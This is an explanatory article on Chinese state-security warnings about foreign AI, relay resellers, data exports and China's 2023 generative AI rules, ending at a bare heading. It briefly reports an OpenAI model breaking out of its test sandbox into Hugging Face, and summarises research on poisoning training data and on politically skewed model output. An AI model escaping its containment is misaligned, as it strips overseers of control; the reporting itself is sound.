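# China's Ministry of State Security on foreign AI models, apps and data collection

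## What is the Ministry of State Security, and why does it warn the public about AI?

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's civilian agency for foreign intelligence and counter-espionage. The government created it in July 1983 by merging the Communist Party's Central Investigation Department with the counter-intelligence sections of the police. In 2023 the ministry began to address ordinary citizens directly, mostly through an account on the messaging platform WeChat, and it soon began warning them about artificial intelligence. Its warnings cover foreign AI models (those that companies outside mainland China develop and serve, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude) and some apps and devices that contain AI. The ministry presents these as ways for Chinese data to leave the country and for hostile ideas to enter.

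The MSS is formally a department of the State Council, China's cabinet, but its more important line of command runs to the party. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that the ministry reports to the party's top political-legal body. This is the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, which oversees law enforcement and internal security. Chen Yixin has been minister since October 2022. The ministry has branches in every province and its own police force, which can detain and question people. Outside estimates of its staff range from 110,000 to 800,000, partly because so little is public. Its job includes "political security", the protection of party rule, so political rumours can concern it as much as stolen blueprints. It also collects secrets abroad. Western researchers attribute many hacking campaigns to it, and Beijing routinely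 denies that China conducts such operations.

### Who does what

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the approval system for generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content on request), and the MSS has no role in licensing AI products. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security review and register before it offers such a service to the Chinese public.

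The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the ordinary police, deals with cybercrime and checks whether network operators meet their security duties. During 2026, its network bureau had local police inspect AI models and services that had already gone through the CAC's procedures. *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), a report in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, sets out the findings the bureau gave on 6 December. The bureau found that most operators focused on reducing wrong outputs from their models but could not show that they controlled where the outputs and their data went afterwards. It reminded companies that filing, in which a provider submits a service to the CAC before launch, is an entry procedure and does not prove that the service is secure. A firm that builds an app on someone else's filed model still has to complete its own registration and assessment.

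The MSS gets involved when a matter concerns espionage or state secrets. Its main legal basis for this is 全国人民代表大会常务委员会's *中华人民共和国反间谍法* (2023), the Counter-Espionage Law, which the standing committee of China's legislature revised in April 2023. Article 6 puts state security agencies in charge of counter-espionage and tells the police, the secrecy authorities and the military to cooperate with them. Under Article 36, state security officers who find a cyberattack or online content connected with espionage are supposed to notify the responsible department, which then orders the internet company to fix the flaw, take down the app or close the site. The MSS itself may order a company to repair a vulnerability, stop a transmission or suspend a service only in an emergency.

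The same chatbot app could therefore concern the CAC because it lacks approval, the police because its operators sell customers' details, and the MSS because an engineer typed a classified design into it. The agencies also publish on each other's platforms. Chen, for example, published his longest recent statement on AI in the CAC's journal.

### The turn to publicity

The ministry opened its WeChat account on 31 July 2023 and published its first post the next day. The Star's *China’s spy agency takes to WeChat in espionage crackdown* quotes the post's opening call: "The entire society must mobilise against espionage!"

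The account followed the Counter-Espionage Law, which had taken effect on 1 July. Several of the law's articles describe work that such an account could do. Article 2 calls for open work alongside secret work, and for specialists to work together with the masses. Article 13 makes governments at every level responsible for teaching the public about espionage, requires news outlets and internet services to join in, and has state security agencies guide the effort. Article 16 requires anyone who discovers spying to report it, and requires the agencies to publish a telephone number, a postal address and an online platform for reports. Article 9 provides rewards for people who report spying.

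The law also defines espionage broadly, which helps to explain why a spy agency takes an interest in chatbots. Article 4 covers state secrets, intelligence, and other "documents, data, materials or items" that bear on national security and interests. The law does not list which data qualify. A company's shipping records or a laboratory's unpublished results might, and most people who handle such data are not officials with security training.

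### What a notice looks like

The ministry's notices tend to name a danger, illustrate it with a story, give advice, and end with the 12339 hotline. In 新浪网's *某科研机构人员违规使用AI软件导致泄密 国安部最新披露* (2026), a notice reposted on the portal Sina, the ministry warns people starting new jobs about carelessness at work. It describes "Xiao Li", a researcher at an unnamed institute who tried to save effort on a report by uploading core data and experimental results to an AI application. The ministry says that classified information from his field leaked and that he was "dealt with severely". It advises readers never to process classified information with AI tools on the internet or on any system not cleared for secrets, and to download AI apps only from proper channels, because imitations circulate. The notice ends with the hotline and the reporting website.

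"Xiao Li" means roughly "young Li" and is too common a name to identify anyone. The ministry did not name the institute or the app, say whether the app was foreign, or explain how the information got from the app to anyone else. Outsiders cannot check these claims, or those in most of the ministry's other cases.

The ministry's public warnings have become more elaborate in presentation since 2023. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, describes a post in which an AI-generated presenter in MSS uniform tells the story of "Dong", an employee of an unnamed large company. In the story, Dong resented his performance reviews and used a VPN (software that routes traffic around network blocks) to send foreign authorities details of export cargoes, shipping routes and prices. The ministry says foreign parties then intercepted the company's ships and imposed sanctions.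 The presenter's badge number, 012339, is the ministry's hotline number with a zero in front.

Not every notice follows this pattern. A June 2026 notice, reproduced in full in 贵州广播电视台's *AI中转站”风险不容小觑 国家安全部发布提示* (2026) on the provincial broadcaster's site, includes the danger, the advice and the hotline but no case. An August 2026 notice, in 中国网's *警惕AI“自作主张”！规避使用风险这样做* (2026) on a state-run portal, uses a public event instead of an anonymous one. During an internal test, an OpenAI model broke out of its isolated environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This notice is much easier to check against other accounts than anything about Xiao Li.

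The ministry's notices are advice, so ignoring one is not in itself illegal, but the conduct it warns against may still be an offence under other rules. Under the Counter-Espionage Law, serious spying can be prosecuted as a crime. Lesser cases can bring up to 15 days' detention and a fine of up to 50,000 yuan, or more if the offender profited. An organisation can be fined 500,000 yuan. Unlawfully obtaining or holding secret documents can bring ten days' detention, even where no foreigner is involved.

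It is less clear whether these provisions apply to someone like Xiao Li. Espionage under Article 4 generally requires collusion with a foreign body or spy organisation, and a researcher who is simply in a hurry is not colluding with anyone. Asking a foreign chatbot for a recipe is not espionage under any reading of the text. Secrecy rules and workplace discipline fit Xiao Li's case better, and two other offenders in the same notice received party and administrative penalties.

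### Education and suspicion

The fullest outside analysis of the campaign is *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness* (Purbrick, 2025), written for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. Martin Purbrick drew on 269 of the ministry's posts and found that they aim both to teach people about real threats and to instil suspicion of foreigners, with particular hostility toward the United States and the West. He thinks the ministry also benefits from talking to the public, as security services in other countries now do, because this sheds some of its reputation for secrecy and builds support for its work.

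Purbrick's evidence is the wide range of situations in which a foreigner turns out to be a spy in the ministry's stories. In one, an attractive blogger pays a student in Tibet to film places near military sites. In another, a foreign contact offers a visiting scholar paid consulting work. The ministry also warns about smart televisions that show illegal foreign broadcasts and card games with the wrong maps, and it tells tourists to watch for "spy traps". Its stories give a favorable picture of citizens who call the hotline. Purbrick thinks the rhetoric encourages paranoia, though he concedes in a note that the paranoia has grounds, since the CIA released two polished recruitment videos aimed at Chinese nationals in May 2025.

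Purbrick's account interprets what the ministry wrote. It offers no evidence of how readers responded, and few of its examples involve AI. The AI notices fit the account unevenly. The August 2026 notice fits because it describes an American model running out of control and tells readers to avoid foreign AI tools of unknown origin. Xiao Li's story involves no foreigners, and the June 2026 notice is largely about shady businesses operating inside China, but the educational half of Purbrick's account explains both well. The security services can't supervise every employee who uses a chatbot, so the ministry has a practical reason to try to improve people's habits.

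### The AI warnings, 2023 to 2026

The ministry published its first long piece on AI, a general survey, on 16 November 2023. *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin, translates the piece's title as "How to Resolve the National Security Challenges Brought by Artificial Intelligence". The ministry used ChatGPT as its example and wrote that AI "may fundamentally change the existing national security landscape in the near future", as translated in Cai's *China’s spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology*.

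The most detailed English account of the ministry's warning is *Chinese authority warns AI may greatly alter national security landscape* (2023), from the party-run newspaper Global Times. The ministry warned that AI could help thieves gather sensitive information in bulk and help hackers mount covert attacks on chosen targets at any time. It also warned of data poisoning, in which someone slips malicious material into a model's training data. Its examples were a driving system that causes accidents and media content that sways public opinion. The ministry said AI could unsettle the economy and society, and through them politics, by replacing human labour. In war, autonomous weapons could pick out targets and hide who had launched the attack, while networks linking commanders and operators would widen the range of strikes.

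The ministry proposed mild remedies in the article: clearer laws on privacy and data, more care from companies and users, and international exchange. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden had met in San Francisco the day before it was published and, according to the Chinese statement, had agreed to cooperate on AI governance. The ministry cited ChatGPT as a sign of how quickly the technology was moving, but was not yet telling people what information to keep out of chatbots.

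Later warnings were narrower:

- 5 August 2025: false and biased material in training data, as reported by Zou (2025), in *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*. Deepfakes, fabricated images or recordings of real people, were the subject of another notice that year.
- 8 June 2026: AI relay services, intermediaries that resell access to many models through one interface.
- 5 August 2026: AI systems that act on their own initiative, after the Hugging Face break-in.
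- September 2026: an essay by Chen on six principal risks of AI, which Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, dates to the weekend before 14 September.
- 19 November 2026: the theft of personal data and its movement abroad, with no particular focus on AI, in a notice carried by 光明网's *涉及个人信息安全，请注意！* (2026), the website of a party newspaper.

Xiao Li's place in this sequence is uncertain. Sina posted the text on 14 June 2026, but the text is dated "today (24th)", so the ministry must have issued it earlier.

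### Shut out from both sides

People in mainland China are not supposed to use foreign AI models, and obstacles on both the Chinese and foreign sides make the models hard to reach, so warning the public about them may seem odd.

China itself restricts access to foreign AI services through network blocking and approval rules. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* notes that China has long blocked the ChatGPT app. A foreign company that wanted to serve the public openly would have to go through the CAC's review, like any other company.

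The suppliers also impose bans. OpenAI publishes a list of the places it serves and treats everywhere else as unsupported. Under its current policy, *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, it may block or suspend accounts that use its services from those places or offer them to others there. For some time, Chinese developers could still use its models through the API, which lets programmers build a model into other software, but OpenAI blocked that access in July 2024.

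Anthropic's terms also rule out use in China, but the company said in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese companies were still getting access, for example through subsidiaries registered in other countries. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the new rule, announced in September 2025, bars any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates.

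Anthropic's reason closely resembles the ministry's, but it concerns Chinese companies, which Anthropic argued face laws that can compel them to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. Anthropic is right on the narrow legal point. Articles 26 and 32 of the Counter-Espionage Law require organisations to cooperate when state security officers, with approval from a city-level chief or higher, request files and data in a counter-espionage case, and Article 59 penalises refusal. The law limits such requests to what the case requires, but its text doesn't show how closely officers keep to that limit.

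RTÉ found that some people in China still use ChatGPT or Claude through a VPN. Others buy access from the relay services mentioned in the ministry's June 2026 notice.

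## How does the ministry say AI carries Chinese data abroad?

The ministry has warned about two ways people in China reach foreign AI models. Someone in Shanghai who uses ChatGPT through a VPN sends every prompt to an American company, and someone who buys access from a relay service also exposes their prompts to the reseller. The ministry has also warned about leaks that don't involve a foreign AI company, from badly configured open-source tools and from agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) with too much control over the machine.

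### Typing secrets into a chatbot

Minister Chen made the broadest claim in his September 2026 essay. He wrote that some users in China lack security awareness, process sensitive information with overseas AI products and send data abroad, resulting in "large-scale leakage of domestic data".

The passage gives no figure for these leaks and describes no specific case. Elsewhere in the essay, Chen writes that more than 500 million people in China used AI products by June 2026 and that models processed over 140 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day. Those figures cover all AI use and appear in a point about political rumours.

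Just before the claim about leaks, Chen writes that foreign intelligence agencies use AI-driven web crawlers, data mining and profiling to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information. He does not say that these agencies read what Chinese users type into ChatGPT. Crawlers gather what is already exposed online, and he offers no evidence that the company receiving a user's prompts passes them on.

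An AI provider can read the prompts that users send it. Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the provider but not after it arrives, because the model needs readable text to produce an answer. How long the provider keeps the text and whether it trains models on the text depend on the product and the settings.

The ministry is right that a careless official can reveal internal work to a foreign company. In a threat report published in February 2026, OpenAI described a banned account that it linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and later to edit progress reports on similar operations.

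This does not establish that an intelligence service collects prompts. One could, since American companies, much like Chinese ones, must obey lawful orders from their own government, but Chen's essay gives no example of it.

### Xiao Li and Ms Wu

In the ministry's best-known case of an AI upload, the researcher Xiao Li put core data and experimental results into an AI app. Guizhou Radio and Television Station (贵州广播电视台) dates the ministry's announcement to July 2025, almost a year before the repost on Sina. The ministry never said whether the app was foreign, so the case isn't evidence about foreign AI in particular.

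The other two cases in the notice don't involve AI, but the ministry treats all three as carelessness. One employee talked about a classified project at a colleague's home, where a relative overheard him and posted the details online. Another photographed the first page of a secret document and shared it on WeChat.

Secrecy law also explains why the ministry might not trace where Xiao Li's data went. 贵州广播电视台 cites Article 31 of the State Secrets Law, which forbids anyone to store or process state secrets on a system not cleared for them. A researcher who uploads secret material to an uncleared app breaks that rule, wherever the app's servers are and whether or not anyone reads the material. Under Article 398 of the Criminal Law, even a negligent leak of state secrets can be a crime if the circumstances are serious. Investigators can therefore close such a case without establishing whether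 anyone abroad read the material, and the notice gives no indication of whether anyone did.

A Beijing court asked for more proof in a case about ordinary business data. Legal Daily reported in November 2026 on a Ms Wu, who worked in an insurance company's legal department. In July 2024, on a manager's recommendation, she uploaded a table of audit problems to an outside AI platform. The company dismissed her a month later. It argued that the platform collected and kept user data to improve its models, which created a serious risk of the information being leaked or stolen.

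The court rejected this, finding that Wu had not meant to leak anything, that the company had never banned outside AI tools, and that it could not show that the table was confidential or that any information had got out. According to 贵州广播电视台, the court also held that the company could not dismiss her for a leak presumed only from a platform's general terms on keeping data. The company had to take her back and pay her more than 46,000 yuan, and it lost its appeal.

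This was a labour dispute, in which the employer bears the burden of proof, so the judgment doesn't bind anyone investigating state secrets. In 2025 a court in Shanghai reached the opposite result. It upheld the dismissal of an employee who had put customer and business files on a personal cloud drive, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement, knew the rules and had taken the files out of the company's control. An upload can therefore be a breach in itself if the rules are clear enough. Whether anyone outside obtained the data is a separate question, but the ministry's notices tend to conflate the two.

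### Relay services

The ministry is much more specific about AI relay services. In its notice of 8 June 2026, it says they attract customers by offering Chinese and foreign models in one place, often below the official price, and by accepting ordinary Chinese payment methods. They also let customers get around limits on network access, supplier authorisation and cross-border transfers. The ministry concedes that relays fill a gap in the market.

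It then sets out four risks:

- Relays keep what users submit on their own servers. Some lack proper encryption and controls, and some secretly hold on to the data and sell it to other model companies for training.
- Some pass off a weaker model as a stronger one, or cut computing power and switch off checks to save money. The answers get worse and may mislead the user.
- Some contain backdoors through which criminals can plant malicious code, steal account keys and cloud credentials, or take remote control of a device.
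- Some send users' inputs to servers abroad without the required qualifications or security assessment. This could expose personal data, trade secrets or even state secrets.

Only the fourth is necessarily about data leaving China. The second is consumer fraud. In the first, the ministry doesn't say whether the companies buying the data are Chinese or foreign. Chinese developers could use records of a strong American model's answers to train their own models, and US companies already accuse some of them of doing this without permission.

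The ministry tells readers to choose platforms with official direct connections and proper authorisation, and to avoid those with no clear origin, qualifications or safeguards. It also advises them to mask personal details and project material before submitting anything, change their access keys regularly, and turn off data sharing and other functions they don't need. If they notice odd charges, an unexplained account ban or irregularities in their data, they should stop using the service, change passwords, scan for viruses and keep the evidence.

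The notice does not tell readers to avoid foreign models as such. But developers in mainland China can hardly follow its advice and keep using Claude or GPT, because Anthropic and OpenAI offer no official connection there. Most readers who followed the advice would end up using a Chinese model.

The ministry doesn't name any relays, describe any victims or estimate how many operators misbehave. Some of its claims are plausible because of how relays work. Prompts and answers pass through a relay in readable form, so it can copy both without the customer noticing. A relay can also easily swap models, because the customer sees only the returned text and the model name the relay gives it. The backdoor claim requires an extra step, because a text reply cannot infect a computer by itself. The customer has to install the relay's software or run an agent that executes the instructions it receives.

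*China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026), a press report, supports the ministry's account of demand. It describes a thriving grey market in which more Chinese developers are using relays to reach American models, largely because those models are better at writing code. This makes the privacy risk more serious, since programmers may well submit a company's source code. However, the report includes no tests of relays, and its account of abuses comes from the ministry.

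MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) interprets the notice as a sign that Beijing is extending its scrutiny from AI developers to the businesses that connect users with them. The ministry links its warning to a CAC campaign against disorder in AI applications.

### When data may leave the country

The security assessment mentioned in the fourth risk is the data-export assessment, a CAC review that certain organisations must pass before sending data out of China. It is separate from the service security assessment that accompanies filing.

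Under rules the CAC issued in March 2024, an organisation needs this review to export "important data", which broadly means data that could harm national security, the economy or public safety if leaked. It also needs the review if, since 1 January of the current year, it has sent abroad the ordinary personal information of more than a million people, or sensitive personal information, such as medical records, of more than 10,000. Operators of critical infrastructure generally need the review to export any personal information. Exemptions include some transfers needed to carry out a contract. Smaller transfers may require only a standard contract or a certificate, and the smallest often require neither.

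One programmer who pastes a few lines of code into a foreign chatbot is unlikely to reach these thresholds, but a relay that forwards prompts from many thousands of customers might, and it may not know how much personal information they contain. The ministry's fourth risk is therefore a real legal problem, although the notice gives no example of a relay that broke the rule. The secrecy rules applied in Xiao Li's case have no such threshold and cover any transfer of state secrets, however small.

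### Open-source tools with the door left open

In late December 2025 the ministry described a leak that may not have involved a foreign AI supplier. According to a rough English account in Singh (2025), *China Issues Warning Over Foreign AI Deepfakes Targeting National Security*, staff used open-source AI without proper protection, and someone using foreign IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections on the internet) downloaded sensitive material without needing a password. Singh says the staff were the ministry's own employees, which looks like a misreading.

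A fuller Chinese version with the same details appeared in June 2026 on 保密观, an account devoted to protecting state secrets. In it, "Xiao Wang", who worked at an unnamed state body, tried a popular open-source AI tool to analyse an internal document, without a security assessment or approval. His computer system was open to the public internet by default and he had set no password, so attackers could enter the internal network freely. Sensitive files were soon being sent to a foreign IP address. 保密观 retold Xiao Li's story alongside it.

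Neither account names the tool or calls it foreign. The leak as described came from the open connection and the missing password, which would have exposed the files even if the tool had been Chinese. A foreign IP address shows only where the last connection came from, which doesn't identify the thief because attackers commonly rent or hijack servers in other countries. A foreign intelligence service or a criminal in China could have taken Xiao Wang's files.

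Still, this route has the best independent support. The Chinese security company Qi'anxin (奇安信, 2025) used its internet-mapping platform to look for large models that organisations were running on their own systems, and found that 88.9% were open to the internet without authentication. Anyone could use them, and an intruder might be able to extract data, interrupt the service or delete the model files. At the time, Chinese government departments and state companies were rushing to install models after the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets others download its models.

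The percentage probably overstates the share of private installations that are exposed, because an internet scan misses models behind a company's firewall. Qi'anxin also sells protection against such exposure. Still, the finding suggests that Xiao Wang's mistake was fairly common, and the boom that left so many systems exposed was in Chinese AI.

### Agents, black boxes and power banks

Agents add to the danger because users may let them open files, run commands and log in to other services. Chen singles out the open-source "lobster" tools that became popular in early 2026. "Lobster" is a Chinese nickname for OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. Chen writes that such tools have "structural" problems that can let outsiders remotely take over the permissions that manage a device and can leak users' sensitive information.

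He offers no case here either, but data can leave through an agent in at least two ways. The agent sends parts of the files it reads to the model it uses, so the company running that model can see them. An attacker who takes over the agent can also reach everything the user allowed it to reach. Only the first risk depends on which company runs the model, and an open-source agent can often work with either a Chinese or a foreign model.

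The ministry's August 2026 notice, on 中国网, sensibly advises users to give an AI tool only the permissions it needs. It also tells them to keep identity numbers, bank card numbers and home addresses out of AI apps. It calls closed models (those whose developers don't release them for others to run) "black boxes", because users can't see how they process data. This is a fair criticism of GPT and Claude, and it applies equally to closed Chinese models. Running a downloaded open-weight model locally partly avoids the problem, provided its owner secures it with a password.

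Two notices from July 2025 belong to the same campaign but contain less information about AI services. On 16 July the ministry warned that hostile actors could use AI tools to steal sensitive data, according to Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025). In that case the thief uses the AI, and the victim doesn't have to have used a chatbot. On 30 July the ministry warned about the power banks that people rent to charge their phones. According to MLex's *China's intelligence agency cites foreign threats in power bank, AI ecosystems* (2025), it alleged that "foreign espionage agencies or ill-intentioned actors" used them to steal personal data, but didn't identify any. A tampered power bank could attack a phone through its cable without using AI.

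### Would a Chinese model be safer?

Using a Chinese service that stores its data in China reduces some of these risks. Chinese regulators can inspect the company and order it to change its practices, and a foreign government would find it harder to demand users' prompts. From Beijing's point of view, these are advantages even without proof that OpenAI or Anthropic has given anything to American intelligence.

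In August 2026, the secretariat of China's cybersecurity standards committee published a guide for individual AI users, according to Guizhou Radio and Television (贵州广播电视台). The guide recommends models that have completed regulatory filing and tells users to check whether the provider will train on what they type.

Filing doesn't guarantee that an AI tool is safe to use with sensitive data, though, as the police inspections of 2026 showed. The ministry seems to accept this for secrets. In the August notice, it tells staff of government bodies and research institutes to keep classified files, work materials and sensitive internal information out of all online AI tools, including Chinese ones. The same caution makes sense for personal data. A hospital clerk who pastes patient records into a filed Chinese chatbot may keep them inside the country, but still gives them to an outside company without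 the patients' consent.

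## Why does the ministry see an ideological threat in foreign AI, and what do the 2023 rules do about it?

A Chinese model that has completed filing might keep users' prompts in the country, and it must give answers the party can accept. The ministry cares about both. "Ideological security" is the official term for protecting the Communist Party's leadership and doctrine from rival ideas. The ministry has used it in warnings about propaganda made with AI, false material in training data, and bias in the models. It often treats these as one problem, but only bias would be a reason to distrust models because they are foreign, and the ministry has said the least about it.

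### Propaganda made with AI

In its notice of 16 July 2025, the ministry said it had found hostile foreign forces making deepfake videos to mislead the Chinese public and stir up panic. It also accused certain Western countries of running large numbers of social media accounts that inflame arguments over gender and labour disputes. Global Times, which reported the notice, does not name any video, platform or country.

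The notice does mention one unnamed foreign AI model, but in a passage about privacy. A fault in an open-source library had let some users see the titles of other people's chats and, in some cases, their names and payment addresses. The description matches a ChatGPT bug that OpenAI disclosed in March 2023. The ministry argued that foreign spies could use such details to recruit people, which is possible but unrelated to propaganda.

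According to Singh, the ministry repeated the deepfake accusation in December 2025 in much the same words. Chen put propaganda first among the six risks in his September 2026 essay. He wrote that hostile forces and people with ulterior motives were using deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) quotes him as saying this could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security".

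Chen didn't specify which models these people use. A propagandist abroad could make the same video with a Chinese open-weight model, and blocking ChatGPT inside China would not stop him. The accusation about fake accounts has some outside support. Reuters reported in March 2024 that the CIA began using false identities on Chinese social media in 2019 to spread damaging stories about Xi's government, but that operation started before generative AI was very useful for this. Chinese officials also seem to do this kind of work, judging by the ChatGPT account that OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement.

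### Polluted training data

The notice of 5 August 2025 concerns the text used to train AI models. According to Zou, the ministry cited research in which training data containing 0.01% false text raised a model's harmful output by 11.2%. The state newspaper 科技日报 (2025) gives another figure, a 7.2% rise when 0.001% of the text is false. The ministry also warned of "recursive pollution", in which one model's false output becomes training data for the next and the errors compound.

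The percentages appear to come from a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper by Alber and colleagues, who planted medical misinformation in the training data of language models. Their work is good evidence that a little bad text can do real harm by making a model give wrong medical information, but they did not try to change a model's politics.

An experiment by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute has the same limit. The researchers wrote documents that began with ordinary text and ended in gibberish, and 250 of them were enough to make a model produce gibberish too, according to Malwarebytes' *You can poison AI with just 250 dodgy documents* (2025). Making a model break down is probably much easier than giving it consistent political opinions.

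Zhang Xi, a professor at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and not the ministry, makes the accusation in Zou's article that foreign-developed models have generated separatist content about Tibet. He offered this as an example of deliberate poisoning, but a model could produce the same content because it had learned from foreign newspapers and books. Zhang also worried about a shortage of good Chinese text, which he put at 1.3% of the data in the world's large-model datasets. Shen Yang of Tsinghua University, whom Zou also quotes, thinks that attempts to manipulate AI on sensitive topics are usually isolated acts and not coordinated conspiracies.

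The ministry connected poisoning to ideology more directly on 21 April 2026, in a notice carried by the news site Huanqiu. The notice described businesses that flood the web with fake reviews and invented products so that chatbots will repeat them, which the trade calls generative engine optimisation. This can work without retraining a model, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. The ministry wrote that anti-China forces abroad "may" use the same channels to spread political rumours and carry out ideological infiltration, but it gave no example. If this did happen, many of the affected chatbots would be Chinese, since most people in China use Chinese chatbots.

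### Do models carry their makers' politics?

In Singh's account of the December 2025 notice, the ministry warned that models learn society's prejudices from their data, entrench discrimination and underrepresent marginalised groups. Many Western researchers have made the same point, and it isn't about foreign ideology. The ministry came closer to describing a foreign ideological threat in its July notice, where it wrote that biased data or deliberately manipulated algorithms can produce "ideologically skewed content", which hostile forces abroad could use to incite unrest. But it did not accuse any foreign company of building a model that produces such content.

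There is decent evidence for the stronger claim, that models tend to reflect the politics of the place where they were made. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked popular models to describe thousands of political figures, then rated how favourable each description was. They didn't ask for the models' opinions, which models often don't give. Western and Chinese models differed in which figures they described favourably, and the same model could describe a person more favourably in one language than in the other when asked in Chinese and English. American models also differed among themselves, so they don't share a single "Western ideology".

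In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate. Chinese-language training data, much of it already censored, might explain part of the gap. But the Chinese models were also more restrictive in English, which suggests that developers' later adjustments matter too.

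Political training may affect work that isn't political. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, reports tests in which the American security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code. With neutral prompts, 19% of the code had security flaws. The figure rose to about 27% when CrowdStrike added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, a detail with no bearing on the task. CrowdStrike did not establish the cause, but thought a side effect of political training more likely than deliberate sabotage. Uren also discusses Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, so he evidently doesn't see deference to a model's owners as a purely Chinese problem.

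The ministry therefore has fair reason to worry that people who rely on an American model for history or politics will absorb an American outlook, and other governments have the same reason to worry about Chinese models. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025) reports that Taiwan's National Security Bureau inspected five Chinese AI apps and warned the public about security breaches and disinformation. The two situations are not quite equivalent, because Chinese law prescribes a political line for AI services. The nearest American measure, an executive order of July 2025, applies to models that federal agencies buy and calls for ideological neutrality.

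### What the 2023 Measures require

The Chinese requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the 2023 Measures), in force since 15 August 2023. Seven bodies issued them: the CAC, the state planning commission, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. The MSS was not one of them, although national security is among the purposes stated in Article 1.

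Article 2 of the Measures covers anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Under Article 22, that includes a company that supplies its model to others through an API. The official questions and answers confirm that the Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. For example, the Measures don't apply to a bank that runs a model only for its own staff.

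Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve including prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendliness. Services must not generate content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the national image, or promotes separatism. The article also bans material that many other countries restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism, and requires providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex and other characteristics.

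Article 7 requires providers to use training data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also work to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. This is the Measures' main provision against polluted data, but it can conflict with Article 4's ban on harming the national image. For example, an accurate account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would be hard to reconcile with that ban.

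If a service produces illegal content, Article 14 requires the provider to stop and remove it, correct the model and report the matter. If a service offered in China from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 has the CAC tell the relevant bodies to take "technical measures and other necessary measures". In practice this mostly means blocking the service, and it does not give Chinese inspectors access to data centres abroad.

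Companies inside China can also cut off access to foreign models. According to Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, a leading app store announced on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, that it was removing almost 100 apps connected with ChatGPT because they lacked the necessary licences. Press reports at the time identified the store as Apple's.

### Getting a service through filing

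Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". Regulators read that phrase broadly enough to include an ordinary public chatbot. Large models now go through a fuller filing, which the CAC developed in practice and the Measures don't spell out.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has built a chatbot. It first carries out the service security assessment, or hires someone to do it, and then sends the provincial internet regulator an application form, the assessment report, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office checks the documents and usually tries out the model. If satisfied, it passes the case to the CAC in Beijing, which does another review and adds successful services to a public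 list.

TC260-003, a technical document from the cybersecurity standards committee, set out the tests in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over in November 2025. It lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of core socialist values, and its main thresholds are:

- **Training data:** reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
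- **Answers:** the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering all the risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must pass.
- **Refusals:** the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

Some of the questions a model should answer are about China's political system, history and heroes, so the limit on unnecessary refusals means a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics altogether. The developer has to teach the model acceptable answers, which may help explain why Pan and Xu found distorted replies as well as refusals.

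Registration is simpler than filing. A company whose app calls a model that someone else has already filed registers with the local internet regulator and does not repeat the full filing. On 30 June 2025 there were 439 filed services and 233 registered apps or functions, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025) reports that the totals had reached 611 and 306 by 1 November. English accounts often use "registered" for both procedures, so it is hard to tell from a headline which one a company has completed.

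A developer who wants to offer the public an app built on GPT or Claude can't use registration, because neither model has been filed. TC260-003 told providers who built on another company's model to choose a filed one. The Measures contain no outright ban on foreign models, so in theory the developer could try to file the whole service. But it would have to answer for training data it had never seen, and Article 7 requires a lawfully sourced model, which is hard to show when the supplier forbids use in China. A downloaded open-weight model is a more realistic starting point, since the developer can retrain it and run it inside the country.

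### Apple's route

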